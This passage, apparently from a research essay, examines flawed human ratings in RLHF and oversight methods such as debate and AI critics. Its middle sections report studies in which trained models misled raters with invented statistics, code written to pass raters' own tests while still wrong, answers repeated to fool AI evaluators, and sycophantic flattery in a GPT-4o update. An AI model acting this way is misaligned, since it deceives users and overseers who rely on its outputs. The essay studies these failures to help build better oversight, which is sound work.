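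OpenAI's contractors took a median of about fifty minutes to review one short program, and they still missed many of the planted bugs. But writing a full review takes longer than choosing a score, and the contractors may well have spent less time on ordinary ratings. Wen and colleagues' raters are a fairer comparison. They had ten minutes to judge a program and were wrong 31% of the time. Nobody has published a similar figure for Gemini's raters, whose tasks were often easier than judging a program and sometimes harder.

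Pay limits the expertise a developer can expect from raters. GlobalLogic's raters earned $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, which summarises the Guardian's reporting. Contractors for two other firms earned as little as $14 an hour checking answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor, according to an earlier Bloomberg report cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study cost $125 an hour.

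At GlobalLogic's rates, ten minutes of a rater's time costs about $2.70 to $3.50, and fifty minutes about $13 to $17.50. At fifty minutes each, 50,000 ratings would cost $670,000 to $875,000 in wages, a small sum for a company like Google. A developer could therefore afford longer time limits, but doctors and engineers won't work for $21 an hour.

### Rating outside one's expertise

Which tasks raters are assigned may matter more than the time per task. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported on a change to the internal guidelines for GlobalLogic's raters. The old guidelines told raters to skip any task for which they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)", according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. The new ones told them not to skip prompts that needed specialist knowledge, but to rate the parts they understood and add a note that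 they didn't know the field. They could skip a task only if it lacked essential information or contained harmful content.

This rule could turn ignorance into systematic error. Suppose 20 raters compare two answers to a question about drug doses, and only four know enough to see that one answer is dangerous. Under the old rule, the other 16 would skip the question, and the four would choose the safe answer. Under the new rule, all 20 would rate it. If more than 10 of the 16 preferred the dangerous answer, perhaps because it was clearer or worded more confidently, it would win the majority.

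Raters who understand only part of an answer will all tend to judge its clarity, tone and layout. Google could have limited the damage by using the notes about missing expertise to discount the affected ratings, but the reports don't show whether it did.

One rater told the Guardian that she was under pressure to work faster while handling material on chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Futurism relays that she pictured someone who had just been diagnosed looking up what she was editing. Her account shows that such assignments occurred, but not how common they were or whether her ratings were wrong.

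Google disputes that these ratings shape its models in the way the reports imply. It told the Guardian that raters provide outside feedback on its products, and that their ratings help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". Engadget reported that Google responded to the TechCrunch report by saying that raters do a wide range of tasks across many products.

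If Google's first statement is right, GlobalLogic's ratings are not preference data in the strict sense, and the reports are weaker evidence of errors in training than the headlines suggest. But the word "directly" allows for an indirect effect. If a company compares two versions of a model and releases the one raters prefer, it is selecting for what raters like, even if it never uses their scores to train a reward model. This selection is much weaker than RLHF because it chooses among a few candidates rather than rewarding millions of individual answers.

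The reports also rest on few witnesses. The Guardian spoke to ten of Google's AI trainers, who complained of isolation and tight deadlines. Some raters were in a dispute with GlobalLogic at the time. The Nation reports that employees had demanded better pay and job security in April 2025, and Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* relays the Guardian's later report of mass dismissals. CWA, an American communications union that campaigns for such workers, has published more testimony, including a GlobalLogic writer's complaint of being treated like a robot. People in a labour dispute have reason to stress the worst parts of a job, although they also know it first-hand.

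Other raters are much better matched to their work. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes AI companies hiring reporters to judge whether text is clear, accurate and well structured, which is close to an editor's daily work. OpenAI likewise used physicians for HealthBench. The ratings used to train a single model may come from both specialists like these and generalists with a ten-minute limit, and developers don't publish the proportions.

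## What happens when a model is trained on flawed ratings

Rating errors affect a model only if training passes them on. Testing this requires training a model on flawed feedback and checking whether its outputs become better or merely easier to approve. Wen and colleagues did this in 2024 with their passage questions and programming problems. Their raters had misjudged 31% to 43% of the outputs before any reinforcement learning.

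### Three rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards. The oracle reward is what a developer wants, in this case a correct answer or a working program. The human reward is the judgment of a person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic substitute for that judgment, such as a reward model's score.

Wen and colleagues suspected that raising the training reward might raise the human reward but not the oracle reward, since a model that learns to get high scores from a reward model that imitates hurried raters may also get them from real ones. This isn't inevitable, because a trick that works on a reward model can look absurd to a person. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier model that was trained to score well on an automatic measure of summaries and wrote barely readable ones, which anyone could reject.

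Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the passage questions. One was trained on 8,525 human judgements of answers and arguments, collected without a time limit in an earlier study. The other was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people write their own requests and choose the better of two answers. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the team used its automatic substitute for raters, which rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests.

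The models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. Raters judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and no rater saw the same question twice.

### More approval, hardly any more correct answers

After training, raters approved more outputs in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
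|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings from the earlier study | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. Each row has about 100 such questions. If each output got one rating, the true rise could be about 10 to 37 points for the passages and 5 to 32 points for the programs.

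The error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% that guessing would produce. If about half the answers were correct, raters must have accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. A developer who collected new ratings of this model's answers and trained on them would push it towards wrong answers. But because there were only 250 questions, the true error rate may be just slightly above 50%.

After training, the ratings of programs still contained some information, but much less than before. If the errors were random, a developer would need about 135 times as many ratings to get the same information as from perfect raters, compared with about seven times before training.

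Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the passage raters and for nine of the ten program raters, so a few gullible raters are unlikely to have produced the result. With only ten people, the result for programs just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance. Raters also seem to have put in at least as much effort with the trained models. They used their full three minutes on the passages both times, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540), and wrote slightly more tests for them.

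The most informative check was training with the oracle reward instead. On 160 of the 250 questions, this increased correctness, and the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted rose much less. The training procedure could therefore improve the models when the reward was right, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

### How the trained models convinced people

Both the original and the trained models made up evidence for their answers to passage questions, but the trained ones did so more convincingly. One question asked what would happen if money were redirected to open-access journals. The trained model chose the wrong option, that publishers would have more funds, and supported it with what looked like quotations about billions of dollars in economic benefits. Wen and colleagues describe these statistics as invented, and the rater accepted the answer because of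 them.

The trained models' arguments were also more consistent. The original model's arguments sometimes supported one option for several sentences and then concluded that the other was right, which raters noticed. After training, the whole argument usually supported the chosen option, and errors in its reasoning were harder to spot.

Raters usually wrote three to five tests, and the trained model's faulty programs could pass all of them. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test. The trained model's program was also harder to follow because it used nested loops and conditions instead of separate named functions, so the rater relied more on testing.

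In another problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk could give change to everyone in a queue. The original model's program referred to the previous two customers without checking that they existed, and raters quickly noticed this. The trained model's program had no such obvious fault and passed all five of the rater's tests, but it was still wrong.

A rise in approval was to be expected, because the reward imitated the raters' own simple tests. But the raters' tests weren't the ones used in training, and nothing in the reward explicitly favoured code that was hard to read.

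Wen and colleagues tried to detect such behaviour with a probe, a small program that checks a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty. The probe was nearly perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model. One possible reason is that a model can learn to write what raters approve without internally distinguishing honest answers from misleading ones.

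### Stories cut to a tenth of their length

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the experiment may explain much of this result. Their critique appeared on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 and in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that published the original paper.

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the experiment and began by repeating the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. As in the original experiment, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model chose the same letter in about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. Even before training, the model answered B 88.5% of the time. This made them suspicious, so they examined the code.

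The training program cut each story to a few hundred tokens, although the stories average about 5,000. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. Its judgements may be wrong, but it chose the right answer 92% to 95% of the time when given the full stories.

The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but none of the story. Suppose the question is what a character fears most, the final scene reveals the answer, and the model is given only the opening page. The model has to guess, and the reward model can't check the guess against the story. The model can therefore gain reward only by writing a better-sounding argument, and it loses no reward for inventing a quotation.

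Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the reward model the full story. The original model, Llama 2, couldn't handle texts of that length, so they replaced it with Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before answering, instead of answering first and arguing afterwards, and they rewrote the reward model's instructions. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

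### What the repeat experiment can explain

The rise to 72% shows that the original passage experiment wasn't a fair test of ordinary RLHF. A developer who wants a model to answer questions about a document would normally let the model read it, and training made the model more accurate when it could read the passage.

It is less clear which change made the difference. In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new instructions but cut the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, so the missing text explains why the model made so little progress. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text alone doesn't explain the earlier fall. This result contradicts the critique's statement elsewhere that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. Chandna and colleagues didn't test the newer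 model and the new instructions separately, partly because each run with full stories needed eight expensive processors for about three days.

The two sides also define failure differently. In their further run, Chandna and colleagues count a rise in reward with a fall in accuracy as reward hacking. Wen and colleagues mainly found that human approval rose while accuracy stayed about the same. Accuracy near chance in the further run is compatible with that pattern, but only a new study with human raters could show whether the arguments had become more convincing.

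Even the successful run doesn't rule out the effect that Wen and colleagues describe, because training can make a model both more accurate and more misleading. Suppose raters accept 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and a persuasive style adds 15 percentage points to both figures. A model that guesses between two options gets 50% approval, or 65% with the persuasive style. If it can read the story and answers 80% of the questions correctly, it gets 56% approval without the style and 71% with it. Training would therefore reward both accuracy and persuasiveness. The resulting model would answer 80% of questions correctly instead of 50%, but raters would accept 55% of its wrong answers instead of 40%.

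Chandna and colleagues didn't measure how convincing the wrong answers were. At 72% accuracy, more than a quarter of the answers were still wrong.

The reward model in the repeat experiment also had much more information than Wen and colleagues' raters. It received the whole story, and its instructions explained a system that marks which quotations are genuine. The raters had time to read about a sixth of a story and had to check quotations themselves. The repeat experiment shows that a well-informed judge can train a model to be more accurate, but it did not test a judge as poorly informed as those raters.

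### Wen and colleagues' reply

Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately built the flaws into the reward models. Raters with little time can't check a long article for every answer, so a reward model without the article imitates their situation. They added that they hadn't instructed the models to deceive people or rewarded deception directly, and that a flawed reward doesn't by itself make the resulting behaviour intentional. They also said that popular training software often shortens texts, and that the largest AI companies may be able to afford training on long texts but many others can't.

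The defence of the reward model is partly convincing. Someone who reads a sixth of a story often can't tell whether an answer is right, and may well judge it by how it sounds. But a sixth of a story still gives raters some information, and they can search for a quotation that looks suspicious. Wen also pointed out to Chandna and colleagues that the human judges in the earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations.

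The reply is less convincing about the text given to the model. Raters' lack of time doesn't justify withholding the story from the model being trained. If the model can't find the right answer, training can't show whether it would have learned to be right or to be persuasive if it could have learned either. Removing the answer from nearly nine in ten examples defeats the purpose of training on them, even if shortening texts is common.

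Chandna and colleagues are not quite right when they add that the paper never mentions these limits. A table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs as the question, the options, the answer and the argument, without the passage. But the table also leaves the passage out of the model's own inputs, although the model did see a shortened version, so few readers would have realised that the reward model saw none of it. The main text describes the method as a standard RLHF pipeline and presents the misleading behaviour as a natural result of it. The critique does the most damage to the claim that the behaviour arises naturally.

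### What survives the critique

Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three training setups, the one with the Chatbot Arena reward. They expect the same problems with the other passage reward but didn't test it. Their expectation is reasonable because that reward model was not given the story, even during its training on human judgements.

The result for programs is harder to dismiss, partly because the reward was closer to what raters did, although it used no human ratings. The training software cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions short and limited each program to 384 tokens. The token limit could have encouraged dense code, which would explain why the trained model's programs were hard to read. Still, most descriptions were complete, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

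The error rates from before reinforcement learning don't depend on the disputed training. But the passage answers came from a starting model that was close to guessing, so the error rates for passages may not apply to raters who judge a model that has read the story.

Chandna and colleagues also don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern from a different experiment. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top score to more than 80% of a model's responses, a 48% increase. On a test set called Marketplace, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading someone with literally true statements). Satisfaction and misleading language increased together, though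 these results don't show whether any particular reader was misled.

### Gao and colleagues on optimising a reward model too far

Even error-free ratings don't guarantee a reward that is safe to train on. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a fixed "gold" reward model whose scores counted as the truth. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, to imitate the gold model's preferences, and then trained a language model to score highly on the proxy. Because the gold model could score every output, they could track the true reward throughout training, which is rarely possible with human raters.

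The true reward first rose and then fell. The proxy had learned the gold model's preferences only approximately, and more optimisation increasingly favoured outputs that the proxy overrated. Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. As *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) summarises it, the curve for reinforcement learning follows

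R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where R is the gain in true reward, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data it learned from.

The slope of this curve is α − β − β log d, so the true reward peaks when log d = α/β − 1. It returns to its starting level when log d = α/β. The peak therefore comes at 1/e, or about 37%, of the distance at which all the gains are lost, whatever the two constants are. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the true reward peaks at d ≈ 2.7 with a gain of about 1.4. The gain falls to zero at d ≈ 7.4, and beyond that the model is worse than when it started.

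A developer who knows where the peak is can stop there. But the gold model's preferences were correct by definition, so the experiment covers only the errors that the proxy makes in learning from raters. If the raters themselves prefer a flawed answer, using them to measure the true reward will hide the problem, because their approval can keep rising after output quality starts to fall. Wen and colleagues could see the difference between approval and quality only because they had official tests for the programs and answers from careful readers for the passages.

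More comparisons should make the proxy more accurate, but it is hard to say how much they would delay the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit rule for its effect.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent the decline either. The 2024 study found the same rise and fall in methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for the truth. The formula above fitted well, but so did a simple quadratic curve in d, so the exact shape is uncertain. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't stop the decline and may have made it worse, which suggests that the models could exploit other cues.

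### Four AI evaluators with a shared weakness

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, show both the benefit and the danger of training on imperfect judgements. They trained a small language model on school mathematics problems. They asked an AI evaluator "Is the answer correct?" and based the reward on the probability it gave to "yes", rather than comparing the model's solutions with the known answers. In the first experiment, the evaluator was the model itself.

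Training on imperfect judgements soon raised the model's accuracy from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as training with the correct answers did for a second model. Using a frozen copy of the starting model as the evaluator worked about equally well. That supports Leike's claim that checking answers is easier than producing them, although the starting score may have been low partly because the model didn't present its answers in the required format.

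When Rentschler and Roberts continued training for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model's outputs repeated the final answer many times or contained the claim that "the only logical conclusion" was that the answer was correct. The evaluator tended to agree with such statements even when the mathematics was wrong. Rentschler and Roberts compare this to acquiescence bias, people's tendency to answer "yes" in surveys.

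They then averaged the judgements of four evaluators: the model being trained and three fixed models from different developers. If each evaluator had its own weaknesses, a trick that worked on one should have failed on the others. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the model found phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

Averaging removed some of the random error but left the systematic error. Rentschler and Roberts compare this to polling a group of people. But all four evaluators were small language models that had probably learned from much of the same text, so they may share more weaknesses than four people would. Hardly any human rater would accept a wrong sum because the answer appears 20 times, though people might share less obvious weaknesses, such as favoring the confident tone in Hosking and colleagues' study.

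Giving the evaluator a small number of correct answers largely solved the problem. When it saw the true answer for 10% of the training problems, accuracy remained stable, and with 1% it declined slightly. These problems each had one known answer, whereas for a legal memo or a medical recommendation, someone would first have to establish the right answer.

### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

The clearest case in a widely used product involved ratings from users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

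Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account published a few days earlier, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

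OpenAI calls this explanation an early assessment and says that several changes may have contributed, including one to how the model uses its memory of earlier conversations. It didn't publish an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal. The episode is good evidence that training can unintentionally make a model more sycophantic, but weaker evidence of how much the user ratings contributed.

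Gao and colleagues' experiment helps to explain why OpenAI's pre-release checks failed. OpenAI had tried the new model on a small group of users and measured their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers, and how much they used the model. The results looked good, but some of this feedback was the same kind used in the new training signal, so a model that had learned to please users would do well on the test. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the user results.

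A user who gives an answer a thumbs-up is judging a reply to their own question and may want to hear that they are right. They have no instructions, nobody checks their work, and they choose which answers to rate. A paid rater usually judges someone else's conversation, follows written guidelines and can lose the job for careless work. Paid raters have less reason to enjoy flattery, but they also know less about what the user needed. Chandna and colleagues stress this difference, saying that models in real products have learned to mislead people because of user feedback, whereas standard RLHF uses ratings from annotators.

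The distinction between user feedback and paid ratings isn't always clear. One of Wen and colleagues' reward models was trained on Chatbot Arena comparisons, in which people rate answers to their own requests, so these were closer to user feedback than to paid work. Wen and colleagues say such ratings often come from anonymous, untrained people who spend perhaps a minute on them. The other passage reward used judgements from study participants. OpenAI doesn't say how much of GPT-4o's main reward signal came from paid raters, so the episode can't show that paid ratings prevent sycophancy.

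The flattery was also much easier to notice than most expert-level errors. Within two days of completing the rollout, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Few users would notice if an update made ChatGPT more likely to write the faulty "/safedir" check.

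## Whether more time, more raters or AI assistance removes the errors

A developer whose raters make mistakes can give them more time or an AI assistant, hire more raters, or stop relying on ratings. If more time, more raters or AI assistance removes the mistakes, they mostly result from the developer spending too little, and otherwise they reflect a limit of human judgement, at least among the people developers can hire.

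Rushing causes some mistakes. Readers of the QuALITY texts answered correctly 48% of the time when they had less than a minute per text, but about 91% of the time when they could read the whole text. Yet OpenAI's contractors missed many planted bugs in reviews that took about fifty minutes. More time helps when the text contains the answer, but it may not help a rater who lacks the knowledge to recognise that answer.

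### Twenty minutes of research per question

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and then stated how likely each option was to be right. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly. Half of the participants also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4.

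People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%. On average, they would have done slightly better by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. The research raised their confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers, though it raised their confidence in the right ones more. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people treated any detail they could confirm as support for the whole answer.

Ten other people did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two of them got 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, and two got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the results suggest that some non-specialists can do considerably better than 75%, and that seeing a model's answer pulls raters' accuracy towards the model's.

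The freelancers' scores also suggest that a majority vote among those who saw GPT-4's answers without the list would probably have repeated most of GPT-4's mistakes. If each person had a 74% chance of getting any question right, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, but the actual figure was only 4. Scores can be that close together only if people tended to get the same questions wrong, presumably the ones that GPT-4 got wrong.

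In the later part of the study, Recchia and colleagues offered $15 for each correct answer and explicitly allowed people to spend more than 20 minutes, but few did, and accuracy stayed at 74% to 75%. The experiment therefore doesn't show how accurate people would be after a full day's research.

Extra time also helps little if a rater spends it repeating the same check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined 71 cases in which people worked with an AI agent on a task containing a hidden defect. In one task, the program handled refunds wrongly, and rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed the fault. Some people did not deal with a defect even after their checks had produced evidence of it. They did better in a second round, so practice may help more than time alone.

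### How many raters are enough

Most tests of AI systems use one to five raters per item. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a Google Research project that tested whether this is enough. The researchers built a simulator from real ratings, including toxicity ratings of 107,620 social media comments and safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from one to 500.

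One study found that reliable results often need more than ten raters per item. Extra items help more than extra raters when a developer wants to compare a model with the majority verdict, but capturing the range of opinion requires more raters on each item. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) suggests that the best number of raters per item can be higher still, because raters bring the same habits to many items. When the simulation accounted for this, the number rose from 9 to 20 for the toxicity data and from 40 to 100 for the chatbot conversations.

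In both studies, "enough" means that a second team repeating the test would reach the same conclusion about which model is better. That is a sensible goal for toxicity, where people legitimately differ, but the conclusion can still be wrong. If most programmers prefer the faulty "/safedir" check, two teams of 100 programmers will almost always agree on the wrong program.

The earlier example of 100 pairs of programs shows what a majority vote does to each kind of error. If raters err independently within each group of pairs, their majority verdicts are right this often:

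| Raters per pair | 90 pairs with visible flaws | 10 pairs with hidden flaws | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 30% | 88.5% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 21.6% | 91.5% |
| 11 | almost 100% | 7.8% | 90.8% |

Going from three raters to eleven makes the verdicts slightly worse overall. Three raters already make almost no mistakes about visible flaws, so adding more corrects little there, but it makes the wrong verdicts on hidden flaws more consistent.

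A large fact-checking experiment suggests that raters make many of the same mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 people check 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time. Majority verdicts, based on an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time. If five raters were each right 75.1% of the time and made independent errors on equally hard sentences, their majority verdict would be right about 90% of the time.

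The shortfall could have other causes. Some raters said they couldn't judge a sentence, which counted as a mistake, and the gold labels came from other, more careful raters who may also have erred. But the majority verdict of several raters was still wrong on nearly one sentence in five, and more raters of the same kind would probably not have corrected most of those verdicts.

### Adjusting for severe raters

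A developer can also try to correct the ratings afterwards. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, borrow a method from school examinations, where some examiners mark more harshly than others. For a rater choosing between two neighbouring scores, k − 1 and k, the model is

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ.

P(k) is the probability of giving score k, θ is the quality of the output, δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, ρ is the rater's severity, and τ describes how that rater uses this step of the scale. Suppose θ − δ − τ equals 1 for some output. A rater of average severity (ρ = 0) will choose the higher of two adjacent scores 73% of the time, while a harsher rater with ρ = 1 will choose it only 50% of the time. When raters score enough of the same items, a statistician can estimate each rater's severity and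 remove it from the scores.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the method to an older OpenAI dataset in which 15 raters scored news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models. T5 ranked first among the models on the raw scores. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of the two had apparently lost points because an unusually severe rater scored its summaries.

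The new order is tentative. Many summaries had only one rater, and the researchers fitted the formula separately for each source, so the corrected scores may not be fully comparable between sources. They call the work a proof of concept.

The method can't remove a mistake that everyone makes, because it measures a rater's severity only against other raters. If all 15 raters miss the same false statement, the formula attributes their high scores to θ, the quality of the summary. The method also helps little when one person compares two answers, since that person's harshness affects both. In the HealthBench grades, differences in physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variance, so removing them would leave most of the disagreement.

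### Giving raters an AI assistant

More raters of the same kind will miss the same things, but an AI system may detect problems that most of them overlook. McAleese and colleagues had some of OpenAI's contractors start their code reviews from a draft by CriticGPT. These reviews were substantially more complete than the ones contractors wrote alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than the unaided ones. Contractors removed comments more often than they added them, so many bugs missing from the drafts were probably missing from the final reviews too.

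Even modest help can matter when most raters make the same mistake. In the earlier example, one rater in eight spots a hidden flaw, and 80% of the others prefer the flawed program, so only 30% of choices are right. Suppose an AI assistant points out the flaw 60% of the time, and half of the raters who would have missed it believe the assistant. The share of raters who recognise the flaw then rises from 12.5% to about 39%, and the share of correct choices from 30% to 51%. A reward model trained on these choices would learn a very slight preference for the sound program.

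An assistant's mistakes can spread the same way, because every rater who uses it sees similar advice. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may introduce biases, and that "new consistent biases in labels may degrade RLHF performance." They assume catching more bugs leads to a better trained model, but they didn't test this because it would have required separate rounds of data collection and training. Other contractors judged how complete the reviews were, so the measured improvement excludes problems those contractors didn't recognise.

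How much raters defer to an assistant depends on what it shows them. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, people relied on the assistant too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. They did better when they saw only the search results and quotations it had found. As raters got better at the task with experience, even the quotations stopped helping, and the assistant's verdicts and explanations did harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also warns that raters may always defer to an assistant that gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation.

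Jain and colleagues got their best results by having people decide the sentences their AI system was least confident about. On its own, the system was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, but on only 60.5% of the 280 where it was least confident. The majority vote of human raters was right on 71.3% of those 280. Letting people decide them raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving those people the search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

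Roughly three quarters of the remaining mistakes were made by the AI system on sentences where it was more confident and no person decided. It made about 125 mistakes on these other 1,638 sentences, out of about 167 in total at 91.3% accuracy. Training a model on these verdicts would repeatedly expose it to the same mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of when to accept an AI judge's verdict and when to pass the case on, also found confident errors, and argues against letting any automated judge alone make decisions with serious consequences.

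### Debate before human judges

An assistant that argues for a single answer gives a rater little reason to doubt it. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. They hoped that exposing a false claim would be easier than defending it. If so, debate could correct even a mistake that most raters would make alone, because one debater gains by pointing it out.

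Early experiments on debate used the QuALITY texts, and the results depended on who could read the texts. Short debates in 2022 did not improve judges' accuracy. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues gave debaters the text but hid it from the judges, and debate did better than "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate worked in this experiment with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges in the same setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy. Recchia and colleagues summarise those results as also showing that judges became less accurate when a single adviser was more skilled.

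A debater who has the text can quote a passage the judge has never seen. A rater checking the "/safedir" function already has all the code, so these experiments are better evidence about raters who haven't read something than about raters who don't understand it. The benefits of debate were less consistent in later studies where judges had the same information as the debaters.

Comparing debate with a single adviser also favours debate, because researchers usually make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always agrees with the adviser then scores 50%. Real assistants give the answer they rate as most likely, so a judge who always agrees with a good one can score much higher. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had outperformed judges who only read a modern frontier model's own answer.

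In another experiment, the researchers tried a simple form of debate. 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, spending about seven minutes per question. Half first read the model's arguments for both options. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model was right 75% of the time on its own. But people who had read both arguments did better when the model's answer was wrong, which is when a rater is most useful. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

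*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

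The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than that suggests. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its improvement may be a return towards the average. The percentages fit groups of about 92 and 80 people, which is few enough that the difference between the two final scores could easily be due to chance. Claude's debaters and the adviser had to argue whichever side the researchers assigned, so the experiment doesn't compare debate with an assistant that gives its own best answer.

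Adding a vote after the debate raised accuracy by only one to four points. Individuals in the same data averaged 61.3% after a debate, while groups reached 62.5% by simple majority and 65.3% when more confident judges counted for more. Letting judges discuss the question with each other brought no improvement. Confidence was more useful than it had been among the developers in Liu and colleagues' study. Keeping only judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy to 75%, but left just 28% of the judgements. If the discarded judgements come mainly from the hardest topics, a model trained on the rest would learn little about those topics.

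AI judges benefited less consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system, but every method became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger. If that also holds outside games, debate can delay judges' errors but not eliminate them.

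### Rewards that need no rater

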